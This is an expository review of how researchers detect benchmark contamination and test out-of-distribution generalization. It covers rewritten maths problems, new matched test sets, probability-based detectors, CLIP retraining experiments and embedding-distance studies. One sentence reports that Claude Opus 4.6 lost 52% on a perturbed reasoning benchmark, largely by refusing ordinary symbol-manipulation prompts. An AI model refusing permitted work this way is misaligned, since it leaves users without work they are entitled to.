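The best-known test with changed numbers is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the high end of the scores on the variants. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation and hypothesized that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

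A later reanalysis, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026), weakens both interpretations. It retested 20 of the models with a statistical model that lets each template have its own difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change in accuracy, even before correction for testing 20 models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. Four of the eight changes were no longer significant after controlling for number size. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data.

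With only 100 original questions, a small real drop could easily fail to reach significance, so the reanalysis doesn't rule out a drop in the other 12 models, but it does show that much of the evidence for a general effect was weak. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) separates errors of logic from errors of arithmetic and also finds differences between models. With mild number changes, logical errors rose by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B and about 1 point for GPT-4o, and fell by 2 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

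In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed the conditions of problems as well as the numbers. Twelve PhD students edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. They wrote a simple version of each problem, which the original method still solves, and a hard version, which requires a different and more difficult method. Both edits were small and changed the answer.

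One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the second presenter must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. The answer is 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12.

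| Model | Original (%) | Simple edit (%) | Hard edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The large drops on hard edits are poor evidence of contamination, because the edits were meant to make the problems harder. Huang and colleagues examined 20 of o1-mini's errors on problems it had solved in an easier version and attributed 40% of them to memorized techniques or assumptions.

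Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's training set, which developers may use freely, and 115 came from its test set. Because the same editing rules applied to both, the test problems provide a rough control for the difficulty of the edits. After simple edits, MetaMath 13B's score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 45.1% to 35.4% on the training problems and rose from 24.3% to 26.1% on the test problems. This is strong evidence that MetaMath's score on the original training problems depended on the model having seen them, and weaker evidence of the same for Llama.

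The hard edits show no such pattern for o1-mini. Its accuracy fell by 14.6 points on the training problems and 17.4 on the test problems, so greater exposure to the training problems is unlikely to explain the drop.

### A new test written to match the old one

For the third design, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8K. People wrote all of them without help from language models. The researchers matched the estimated number of solution steps and the size of the answers, then checked whether the two tests were comparable:

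- Shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, annotators picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which could not have trained on GSM8K because it didn't yet exist, scored about the same on both. This check is weak, because such old models solve very few problems of either kind.

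Accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drop as 13%, but the GSM1k study itself gives 8%. Most versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Since people found GSM1k no harder than GSM8K, these drops are better evidence of inflated scores than the drops on GSM-Symbolic.

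Leaked test items probably explain only part of the inflation. Models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training may have leaked the reasoning behind the answers but not the questions. They also note that developers can inflate a score by collecting training data similar to the benchmark or by choosing the model version that scores best on it. The Llemma models had almost no drop, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K examples.

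A model whose accuracy drops on new problems may still be able to solve ones it hasn't memorized. Phi-2's accuracy was 6% lower on GSM1k, but it solved more than half of the new problems.

### Results on newer models

Most of the earlier gaps on school mathematics have closed for strong models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 questions as GSM-Symbolic and found that the stronger models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were largely robust to paraphrases and format changes.

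The most striking result in *GSM-Symbolic* was that accuracy fell by up to 65% after the researchers added a detail that should not affect the answer, such as some kiwis being smaller than average. The blog post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 repeat of this experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy again fell sharply. The researchers then removed questions whose added detail a reasonable solver might take into account, such as a reviewer reclassifying three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers. On the 117 of 945 questions that remained, the drop was between 0 and 2 points, indistinguishable from zero.

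This suggests that flawed rewrites caused much of the original effect, but nobody can check the questions directly because Mirzadeh and colleagues never released them. The filter was also a language model, GPT-5.5, and may have been more likely to keep details that language models easily ignore.

Some large drops remain, but they often have causes other than leakage:

- In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which presents competition problems in altered formats, GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, largely because it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols.
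- In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 14.7 points in its thinking mode. Typing errors can make any question harder to read, whether or not it leaked.
- In *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), which uses altered school mathematics problems in Bangla, open-weight models scored 20 to 40 points lower than on the original problems. The gap narrowed when the models reasoned step by step.

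Similar scores on the old and new problems aren't evidence of clean training data either. A model that solves 98% of both has almost no room to show a drop, even if it trained on the entire benchmark. Zhang and colleagues consider it likely that the leading models solve the new problems because they can solve school math problems in general, whether or not GSM8K leaked.

### Detectors based on probabilities

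Other methods look for signs of contamination in the probabilities a model assigns to test items. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on contamination detection, identified eight kinds of assumption behind the methods, and tested three of them. On actual pretraining data, detectors that try to identify individual training items did no better than guessing. Some detectors only appear to work because the seen and unseen items used to evaluate them differ in another way, such as date or topic.

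Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, judge whole datasets instead. Their method, CoDeC, measures the average log-probability of an item's tokens, first with the item alone and then with another item from the same dataset before it. The added item usually helps the model predict the original one if the dataset is unfamiliar, but if the model trained on the dataset, it helps little and may disrupt recall. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items whose probability falls.

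CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, meaning that a randomly chosen training dataset had a 99.9% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. But the two groups also contained different kinds of text, so the comparison is open to Fu and colleagues' objection. The training datasets included Wikipedia and arXiv, while the unseen ones included benchmarks, books newly added to the online library Project Gutenberg, and a system log. A second experiment is more convincing. After the researchers fine-tuned models on a dataset, that dataset's score always rose above 90%.

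A high CoDeC score doesn't show that the test items leaked. Fine-tuning on some MMLU questions also raised the score on MMLU questions the model had not seen. One unseen book scored about 60%, probably because the training data contained many similar books. The researchers treat scores above 80% as a warning and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. The threshold doesn't work for GPT-OSS 20B, which scores above 99% on every dataset because its training for chat and reasoning interferes with the measurement.

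This sensitivity to related data helps detect shallow generalization. A model trained heavily on one benchmark's style may be just as accurate on new items in that style, but CoDeC could still give it a high contamination score. That score would not measure how much the training had raised the model's accuracy.

### Comparison with embedding distance

Embedding distance measures a possible cause of the score changes found with rewritten items. A model may have learned nothing useful from a near neighbour in the training data, and its score may drop on rewritten items for reasons unrelated to that data.

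Huang and colleagues used the embedding of each edited MATH problem to search the 279 originals by cosine similarity. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right original always comes first, was 0.995 for simple edits, where the original method still works, and 0.986 for hard edits, where it doesn't. But o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower on the hard edits than on the simple ones. An embedding search would therefore flag the original as a near neighbour of a hard edit, even though learning to solve the original isn't enough to solve the edited problem.

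Fu and colleagues checked the top ten models on a leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none had disclosed its training data. Outsiders could therefore have tested those models with rewritten items but not with an embedding search.

Researchers with access to the training data can combine these methods by searching for duplicates, having a judge confirm them, and rewriting test items with and without duplicates in the same way. If accuracy falls by 12 points on items with duplicates and by 5 points on the others, harder wording probably accounts for 5 of the 12 points and the duplicates for the other 7. This comparison can't detect any benefit the duplicates give to both groups, which researchers could measure only by retraining the model without them.

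## Removing similar images and removing a whole domain

Largely the same researchers ran two experiments that used this kind of retraining on the image model CLIP. They wanted to know whether CLIP recognizes objects in sketches and paintings because it generalizes from photographs or because it trained on similar artwork. In 2023, they removed the training images closest to the test images in embedding space, and accuracy fell only slightly. In 2024, they trained a model only on images they were confident were photographs, and its accuracy on artwork was less than half that of a comparison model.

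CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained on captioned web images to give each image and its caption similar embeddings. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and selects the phrase with the closest embedding.

Most of the tests come from work on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled images, mostly photographs, in 1,000 classes. Researchers built ImageNet-Sketch (50,889 sketches of the same classes) and ImageNet-R (30,000 cartoons, paintings, sculptures and other renditions) to see how models trained on ImageNet handle unfamiliar styles. CLIP did much better on these tests than ImageNet models, but its training data comes from the open web, which contains many drawings.

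### Pruning to match ImageNet's distance

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) studied versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. For 98% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, the nearest neighbour in LAION was closer than any ImageNet training image. LAION contained near-duplicates of 1,553 of the sketches, compared with only 18 for ImageNet. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had a near-duplicate in LAION, but only 35% of those whose nearest neighbour there had a similarity of about 0.38.

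As in the phi-1 study, items with close matches may simply be easier, so the researchers removed the neighbours and trained CLIP again. They started with about 200 million LAION images, left after removing duplicates within the collection, and added the ImageNet training set. For each test set, they then did the following:

1. For each test image t, they found its highest cosine similarity to any ImageNet training image, c(t).
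2. They removed every LAION image x with cos(E(t), E(x)) > c(t) for at least one test image t.
3. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the remaining images.

After the similar images were removed, each test image was exactly as far from its nearest training image as from its nearest ImageNet image. Each test image had its own cut-off, so the researchers didn't have to choose a single similarity threshold for the whole test.

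Suppose a test image is a sketch of a dog, and its closest ImageNet image has a similarity of 0.55. These invented LAION images would be treated as follows, if no other test image is closer to them:

| LAION image | Similarity to the test sketch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another scan of the same sketch | 0.97 | Removed |
| A different sketch of a dog | 0.72 | Removed |
| A photograph of a dog | 0.50 | Kept |
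| A sketch of two people shaking hands | 0.45 | Kept |

The table below gives accuracy in per cent after the real pruning.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet test photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet, unpruned | None | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 |
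| Pruned against six test sets at once | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

The 5.4-point fall on ImageNet-Sketch is probably not due to chance, because pruning against four other test sets, mostly of photographs, changed the ImageNet-Sketch score by less than 0.7 points. Still, the pruned model scored far above the roughly 14% that the researchers would expect from an ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on photographs. They concluded that high similarity between training and test images was not the main reason for CLIP's performance, and that CLIP learns more general features because its training data is large and diverse.

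They also wrote that they had not measured CLIP's true OOD performance. That would require removing every sketch from the training data, and they thought a classifier for this would need near-perfect accuracy. They saw no obvious boundary for the category, since it was unclear whether it should include, for example, tattoos or small drawings on objects in photographs.

Another weakness of the comparison with ImageNet is that pruning matched the similarity of the nearest image but not the number of images just below the cut-off. After pruning against ImageNet-Sketch, about 8.9 million LAION images had at least 90% of the cut-off similarity to a test sketch, compared with 131,000 ImageNet images. CLIP still had about 68 times as many fairly similar images to learn from.

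### Sorting images by domain

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues returned to the question in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), which distinguishes two kinds of contamination. Sample contamination means that the training data contains copies or near-copies of test images. Domain contamination means that it contains images that share a defining aspect of the test, such as its style, even if they show different things. The handshake sketch in the example contaminates the domain without duplicating any test image.

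To find such images, the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, using three categories:

- Natural images keep the fine texture of real objects and are mostly photographs.
- Renditions have simplified or flat textures, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics.
- Ambiguous images mix the two, fit neither, or consist mainly of text.

The third category largely avoids the boundary problem that the researchers raised in 2023. They no longer had to decide whether a tattoo counts as a sketch, because they could leave such images out of both groups. One person labelled all the images in roughly 19 to 25 hours, at 750 to 1,000 images an hour. Two others relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

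The researchers then trained one classifier to recognize natural images and another to recognize renditions. They set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the validation images it accepted were classified correctly. These strict thresholds lowered recall, and on separate test images the classifiers found only 44% of the natural images and 41% of the renditions.

They applied both classifiers to the 200 million LAION images and to the set that they had pruned against six tests in 2023:

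| Category | LAION before pruning | LAION after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Rendition | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| Ambiguous or uncertain | 63.7% | 64.0% |

At least 6.4% of the pruned set, or about 12 million images, therefore still consisted of renditions. The unpruned set contained nearly 16 million detectable renditions, so pruning removed only about a quarter of them. The real number left was probably much higher, because the classifier had low recall. At the classifiers' default thresholds, the estimate for the pruned set is 11.8%.

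### Training on photographs alone

The strict classifiers selected 57 million natural images, which the researchers call LAION-Natural. They trained a new CLIP model on these images and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. They also cleaned the tests, since some that were meant to contain only renditions included natural images. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 ImageNet-R images, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous.

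The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five cleaned tests of natural images and seven cleaned tests of renditions.

| Training data, 57 million images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random subset of LAION | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| 41 million natural images and 16 million renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |

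The model trained only on natural images had the highest accuracy on natural tests, so it was not worse in general. On renditions, however, it scored 21.8 points below the model trained on a random subset, a relative loss of 55%. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, and the researchers expect the same for larger ones.

The 17.81% score isn't directly comparable with the 44.78% from the pruning experiment, where the model had over three times as many training images and was scored on ImageNet-Sketch alone rather than on an average that includes very crude drawings. The relative losses are a fairer comparison, though they also come from different tests. Pruning near neighbours reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by a relative 11%, a fifth of the relative loss from training without renditions.

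### Why a control on each item can miss a domain

After pruning, no LAION image is closer to a test image than the cut-off for that test image, but pruning doesn't limit how many training images share the test's style. CLIP could learn what dogs look like from photographs, and how lines represent shapes from millions of drawings of other things. It could then recognize a sketch of a dog without having trained on one. The gains on unseen MuSR mysteries were a similar effect in language models.

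A stricter cut-off would not fix this, because cosine similarity combines content and style in one number. In the dog example, any cut-off low enough to remove the handshake sketch at 0.45 would also remove the photograph of a dog at 0.50. The experimenter needs to keep that photograph, because the experiment tests whether a model that knows dogs from photographs can recognize a drawn one. The real pruning seems to have had this problem too. The strict classifier labels fewer than 4 million of the 12.4 million removed images as renditions, although it probably missed some.

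A domain classifier sorts images by style and ignores content as far as possible. Because the test is supposed to be new in style, the classifier is a better control for a claim about unfamiliar styles. It would be a poor check for leaked test items, because a photograph copied from a test would pass as natural.

The 2023 and 2024 measurements are compatible, although the 2024 paper says that its result "directly challenges" the 2023 conclusion. As the pruning experiment found, images very close to the test set account for only a small part of CLIP's accuracy on sketches. But the remaining accuracy doesn't necessarily come from generalizing to an unfamiliar style, because the data left after pruning still contained that style.

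### Objections to the two controls

The pruning experiment used CLIP itself to measure similarity. If CLIP's embeddings place two images far apart, the pruning keeps both, even if a new CLIP model could learn something from one that helps it classify the other. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the measurement with a larger CLIP model, and the two models' nearest-neighbour similarities had a rank correlation of 0.87 for ImageNet-Sketch. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because the larger model had also trained on LAION and could miss the same similarities. The researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee they removed every highly similar image.

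The domain classifiers also build on CLIP, so the 2024 experiment isn't independent of it either. But the researchers trained the classifiers on human labels and measured their errors on other labelled images. The pruning experiment had no comparable check of whether it removed the right images.

A more serious concern is that the classifiers leave 64% of LAION in neither group. A random subset of 57 million images therefore contains about 36 million that are ambiguous or uncertain, while LAION-Natural contains none, and those images could explain some of the 21.8-point gap. Results from the mixed training sets largely resolve this concern, because those sets contain only images that the classifiers sorted confidently. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions raised accuracy on rendition tests from 17.81% to 40.78%, so renditions alone can account for the whole gap. Ambiguous images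 may still help, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect those that mix both styles to help considerably.

The researchers also didn't control which objects appear in each group. Renditions on the web might show the tested classes more often than photographs do, so adding them could teach CLIP about objects as well as style. This difference probably explains little of the gain, since accuracy on natural tests fell slightly when renditions replaced natural images.

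Some transfer between styles remains. The tests have between about 200 and 1,000 classes, so random guessing would score below 1%, far less than 17.81%. Adding natural images to the training data also reduced the number of renditions needed to reach a given accuracy on rendition tests. The researchers conclude that CLIP generalizes slightly to renditions, but much less than others had assumed.

Even the 17.81% may overstate how well a model generalizes from photographs alone. Of the held-out images that the classifier accepted as natural, 95% were natural. At that rate, nearly 3 million images in LAION-Natural would be ambiguous or renditions. The true number is probably lower, because natural images are more common in LAION than in the held-out set, where they make up a third. But a small number of renditions can help a model trained on many photographs.

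### Later experiments on where the accuracy comes from

In 2023, the researchers had left open whether CLIP could learn from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to recognize sketches of dogs, an ability called compositional generalization. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this by training small CLIP models on data they had put together themselves. Every model trained on photographs of all the classes. The researchers varied the artwork and tested the models on sketches of a fixed group of classes:

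| Artwork in the training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Other styles, such as clip art and paintings, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other classes among the test's answer options | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects that are not answer options | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

The fourth row most resembles the pruned LAION data, which had lost the closest sketches but kept many others. The model in that row reached 83% of the accuracy of the model in the last row, and the pruned CLIP model kept 89% of its original accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. Kempf and colleagues therefore suggest that compositional generalization could be the main reason the pruned model did so well, though they say other factors still need to be ruled out. Their training sets had about 0.5 million to 10 million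 images, far fewer than LAION.

In their results, the model trained on clip art and paintings but no sketches scored 10.6 points higher than the model trained on photographs alone. Whether CLIP "generalizes to sketches" therefore depends on whether the experimenter removes only sketches or all artwork. The 2024 experiment was the stricter test because it removed all detectable artwork.

Training on images in the test's style doesn't always raise accuracy. Adding sketches of other answer options to the training data lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps because the model learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes it had seen drawn. On Quickdraw, a set of very simple drawings, a model scored 50.7% on classes it had seen in that style and 1.7% on the others. A domain classifier can therefore show that a test isn't OOD in style, but measuring how much that overlap raised the score requires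 retraining.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma et al., 2025) provides evidence of compositional generalization in larger models. Its test images contained objects that had each appeared in the training data but never all together. CLIP found the image matching a caption about as well for these new combinations as for familiar ones. CLIP's success depended on how often each object had appeared in training. The study tested combinations of objects but did not test combinations of objects and styles, so it makes the explanation of the pruning result more plausible without testing it.

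### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Sorting and retraining require a lot of computing. The 2024 experiments used about 8,000 hours on A100 processors to train 28 models. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make an existing CLIP model forget a domain instead. They continued training it on ordinary captioned images while pushing it to make images from DomainNet, a collection in six styles, indistinguishable from random noise. They compared the result with a model that had the same extra training without the forgetting step:

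| Test | Without forgetting | With forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet photographs | 52.0% | 48.8% |

Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell by 11.7 points, but accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch hardly changed. The model seems to have kept its general ability to recognize sketches but lost features specific to DomainNet, including some that helped with photographs. Son and colleagues present the method as a way to approximate an uncontaminated model, but the approximation appears to be rough for sketches.

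Researchers can also design a test whose style is rare on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on the 2024 experiment, did this for distorted photographs in *LAION-C*. An older test, ImageNet-C, uses distortions such as blur and noise, which are common in LAION. The new test uses six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. The researchers supported their claim of novelty partly with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and spread of two sets of embeddings. With CLIP embeddings, the FID from LAION was about 70 for the new test and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

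This measure avoids relying on single neighbours, but it can still miss domain contamination. If 1% of LAION were mosaics, its mean and spread would barely change, yet a model would have trained on millions of them. The stronger argument for Li and colleagues' test is that its distortions are too strange to be common on the web. Searching LAION with a classifier trained to recognize these distortions could test whether they are rare.

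Researchers still use the older tests. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes ImageNet-Sketch as a test of robustness to a strong style shift from photographs to sketches. *AspectCLIP* (2026), which presents a method for training CLIP, reports higher scores on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R as evidence of robustness to natural distribution shifts. The scores are still a fair way to compare methods that use the same training images, but they are evidence of robustness to an unfamiliar style only if those images included few or no drawings.

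## Whether greater distance predicts worse performance

If embedding distance measures how unfamiliar a test item is, a model should make more errors on distant items than on close ones. Researchers can check this without retraining the model by sorting test items by distance and comparing error rates. CLIP made more errors on distant sketches than on close ones, but a distance score that predicts errors within one test may not show which of several tests is hardest.

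### Vulnerable and repaired code

*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* examines both questions for models that detect security flaws in C and C++ code. It uses 8,065 pairs, each containing a function with a known flaw and the same function after developers repaired it. The two versions often differ by only a few tokens, so a model can't succeed just by recognizing a project's coding style. Half of the functions are vulnerable, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

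The researchers set aside 845 pairs for testing. Some resembled the training data, and the rest formed three groups that each differed from it in a named way:

- New pattern: the training data includes this type of flaw but not this kind of repair. The researchers sorted repairs into kinds by clustering the changed lines.
- New project: the code comes from software projects that they left out of the training data entirely.
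- Later date: the flaw became public in 2024.

Each function's distance from the training data was measured as 1 minus its mean cosine similarity to the k nearest training functions.

The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well this score separates unfamiliar code from familiar code. This is the same measure as the AUC reported for CoDeC. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar function scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose two unfamiliar functions score 0.7 and 0.5, and two familiar ones score 0.6 and 0.4. The unfamiliar function scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

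The best setting had an AUROC of 0.739, averaged over the three groups. It used whitened embeddings from the third layer of CodeBERT, a small language model for code, and only the nearest neighbour. With 100 neighbours, the best result was 0.598. The average over all whitened settings was 0.613, so a developer who can't compare settings on labelled examples should expect a much lower AUROC than the best setting's.

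### Accuracy along the distance scale

The researchers then fine-tuned CodeBERT to classify functions as vulnerable or repaired, and sorted the test functions by distance in the fine-tuned model's own embeddings. Accuracy fell by more than 35 points from the nearest tenth to the farthest tenth, where it was 47.9%. The published averages also give the accuracy in between:

| Distance from the training data | Accuracy |
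|---|---|
| Nearest tenth | 83.4% |
| Next two tenths | about 66% |
| Middle three tenths | about 62% |
| Farthest four tenths | 53.4% |

About half of the fall in performance comes right after the nearest tenth. The researchers removed exact copies of functions from the dataset, but near-copies could remain, and they would be in the nearest tenth. Part of the pattern could therefore reflect contamination instead of a gradual loss of familiarity.

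Distance predicted individual errors much less well, with an AUROC of only 0.593 for ranking wrong answers above correct ones. This is probably partly because the data is paired. The published figures imply that the model gave both versions of a function the same verdict in about two thirds of the pairs from new projects and three quarters of the pairs from 2024. In each of those pairs, one verdict must be wrong, but the two versions are so similar that they usually have nearly the same distance score.

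The score also transferred poorly to another model. When the researchers used distances from the original CodeBERT to sort the answers of Qwen2.5-Coder, a larger language model, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 53.9% and the AUROC for errors was 0.556. Still, distance indicated some of the drop in accuracy that Qwen's own confidence barely reflected, since its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%.

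### Comparing kinds of shift

Distance was least useful for comparing the three groups. The distances below come from the original CodeBERT and the accuracies from the fine-tuned classifier.

| Test group | Mean distance | Accuracy | Pairs with both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | about 0.49 | Not given | 39.5% |
| New pattern | about 0.65 | Not given | 22.5% |
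| New project | about 0.65 | 51.7% | 18.9% |
| Later date | 0.705 | 57.4% | 19.8% |

Code from 2024 lay farthest from the training data, but accuracy was lowest on new projects. The 5.7-point difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could be due to chance. The researchers also trained each model only once, and they set aside the new projects before selecting the 2024 code, so the new-project group may contain some recent code. The results don't firmly establish that new projects are harder than 2024 code, but they give no support to 2024 code being harder, as the distances would predict.

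The researchers attribute the classifier's lower accuracy on new projects to where repaired code from those projects falls in the embedding space. The repaired functions from new projects were the only ones that lay closer, on average, to the centre of the vulnerable training code than to the centre of the repaired training code. The classifier wrongly flagged 50.7% of them as vulnerable, compared with about 40% for 2024 code, a rate implied by the published accuracy. It missed about 46% of vulnerabilities in both groups, so the difference in accuracy came almost entirely from false alarms.

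Plain nearest-neighbour distance ignores the neighbours' labels, so it can't distinguish a function near repaired code from one equally near vulnerable code. A score that uses those labels captures some of this difference. When all the repaired test functions were ranked by their relative closeness to vulnerable and repaired training code, the false-alarm rate rose from 9.4% in the safest tenth to 58.8% in the riskiest.

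Distance also failed to account for differences between types of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Mean distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing outside a block of memory | 0.546 | 72.2% |
| Using memory after releasing it | 0.566 | 54.2% |
| Following an empty pointer | 0.659 | 60.0% |

The first two types are almost equally far from the training data but differ by 18 points in accuracy. The researchers suggest that a short snippet may not show when a program releases memory and uses it again, which would make that flaw hard to detect at any distance.

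### New categories in materials science

Materials scientists often test generalization by leaving a category out of the training data, such as every material that contains magnesium. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) ran more than 700 such tests, focusing on predictions of formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from its elements. Each test left out a chemical element, a row or column of the periodic table, or a type of crystal symmetry.

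Most of the tests were easy. The researchers measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. In one large database, a neural network scored above 0.95 on 85% of the tests that excluded a single element. A much simpler model built from decision trees did so on 68%.

To find out why, Li and colleagues reduced the models' representations of the materials to two dimensions. They then estimated the density of training materials around each test material, and counted the test material as inside the training region if that density exceeded a threshold.

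| Excluded from the training data | Test materials inside the training region | Prediction results |
|---|---|---|
| Structures with five or more elements | 92% | Lower average error than on ordinary held-out materials |
| Magnesium | 76% | Much lower R² outside the region |
| Oxygen | 13% | R² above 0.9 inside the region, near 0 outside |

Other researchers had described large neural networks' success on structures with five or more elements as an emergent ability. The map suggests that the models were mostly interpolating between familiar materials. A test can therefore be OOD by a specified criterion, such as the number of elements, and still require little generalization to unfamiliar examples.

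These results support using distance within a test, since the map separated well-predicted oxygen compounds from badly predicted ones. But the neural networks' maps came from embeddings that the tested models had learned. Most contamination checks use embeddings from a separate model, which may miss differences that matter to the tested one. Even in these results, density tracked error only on average, and many materials did not fit the pattern.

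In the largest database, increasing the training set from about 10,000 to one million materials made the average error on hydrogen compounds five times as large and made the model systematically overestimate their energies. This contradicts the idea that closer training data means fewer errors, because with a fixed embedding model, adding training items can only reduce a test item's nearest-neighbour distance or leave it unchanged.

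### When the ranking runs backwards

A distance score can even place unusual items closer than ordinary ones. Saghir (2026) studied this in *Useful Features, Backward Scores* using a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Saghir summarized how the model's internal representation of each text changed from layer to layer, then measured the text's distance from the average of a set of ordinary texts. One test used a hate speech dataset, with ordinary tweets as the familiar group and hateful tweets as the unfamiliar group.

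The distance score had an AUROC of 0.444, so hateful tweets tended to score lower than ordinary ones. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so the features contained useful information. The hateful tweets' centre was farther from the reference point, but the tweets were packed more tightly around that centre.

Suppose the reference point is 0, ordinary texts lie at −4, −2, 2 and 4, and hateful texts lie at 1 and 1.5. The centre of the hateful texts is 1.25, which is farther from the reference point than the centre of the ordinary texts, 0, even though every hateful text is closer to the reference point than every ordinary text.

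Saghir found the same reversal on a separate set of ironic tweets, using a score based on the ten nearest neighbours. Distance worked well on spam messages, but some apparent successes came from text length. Another distance-based score had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam, which fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared messages of similar length. These experiments tested whether distance identifies a group of texts, not whether a model makes more errors on them. A developer who uses distance to choose texts for review would still face the same problem.

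### Choosing OOD tests

Benchmark designers have also used similarity to select OOD tests. The datasets in BOSS, a 2023 suite of language tests, were chosen partly for their low semantic similarity to the training dataset and partly for how far performance dropped on them. Selecting by performance drop makes the tests more demanding, but it means their difficulty can't independently confirm that low similarity causes errors.

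*OODBench* has a similar problem with images. It uses models like CLIP to score how strongly an image matches each object in it, and selects objects with unusually low scores or ranks. These are often background objects or objects in an unusual form. Objects go into the hard set if several scoring models agree on them and into the simple set otherwise. People then check the selections. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, and current models perform notably worse on them than on ordinary data.

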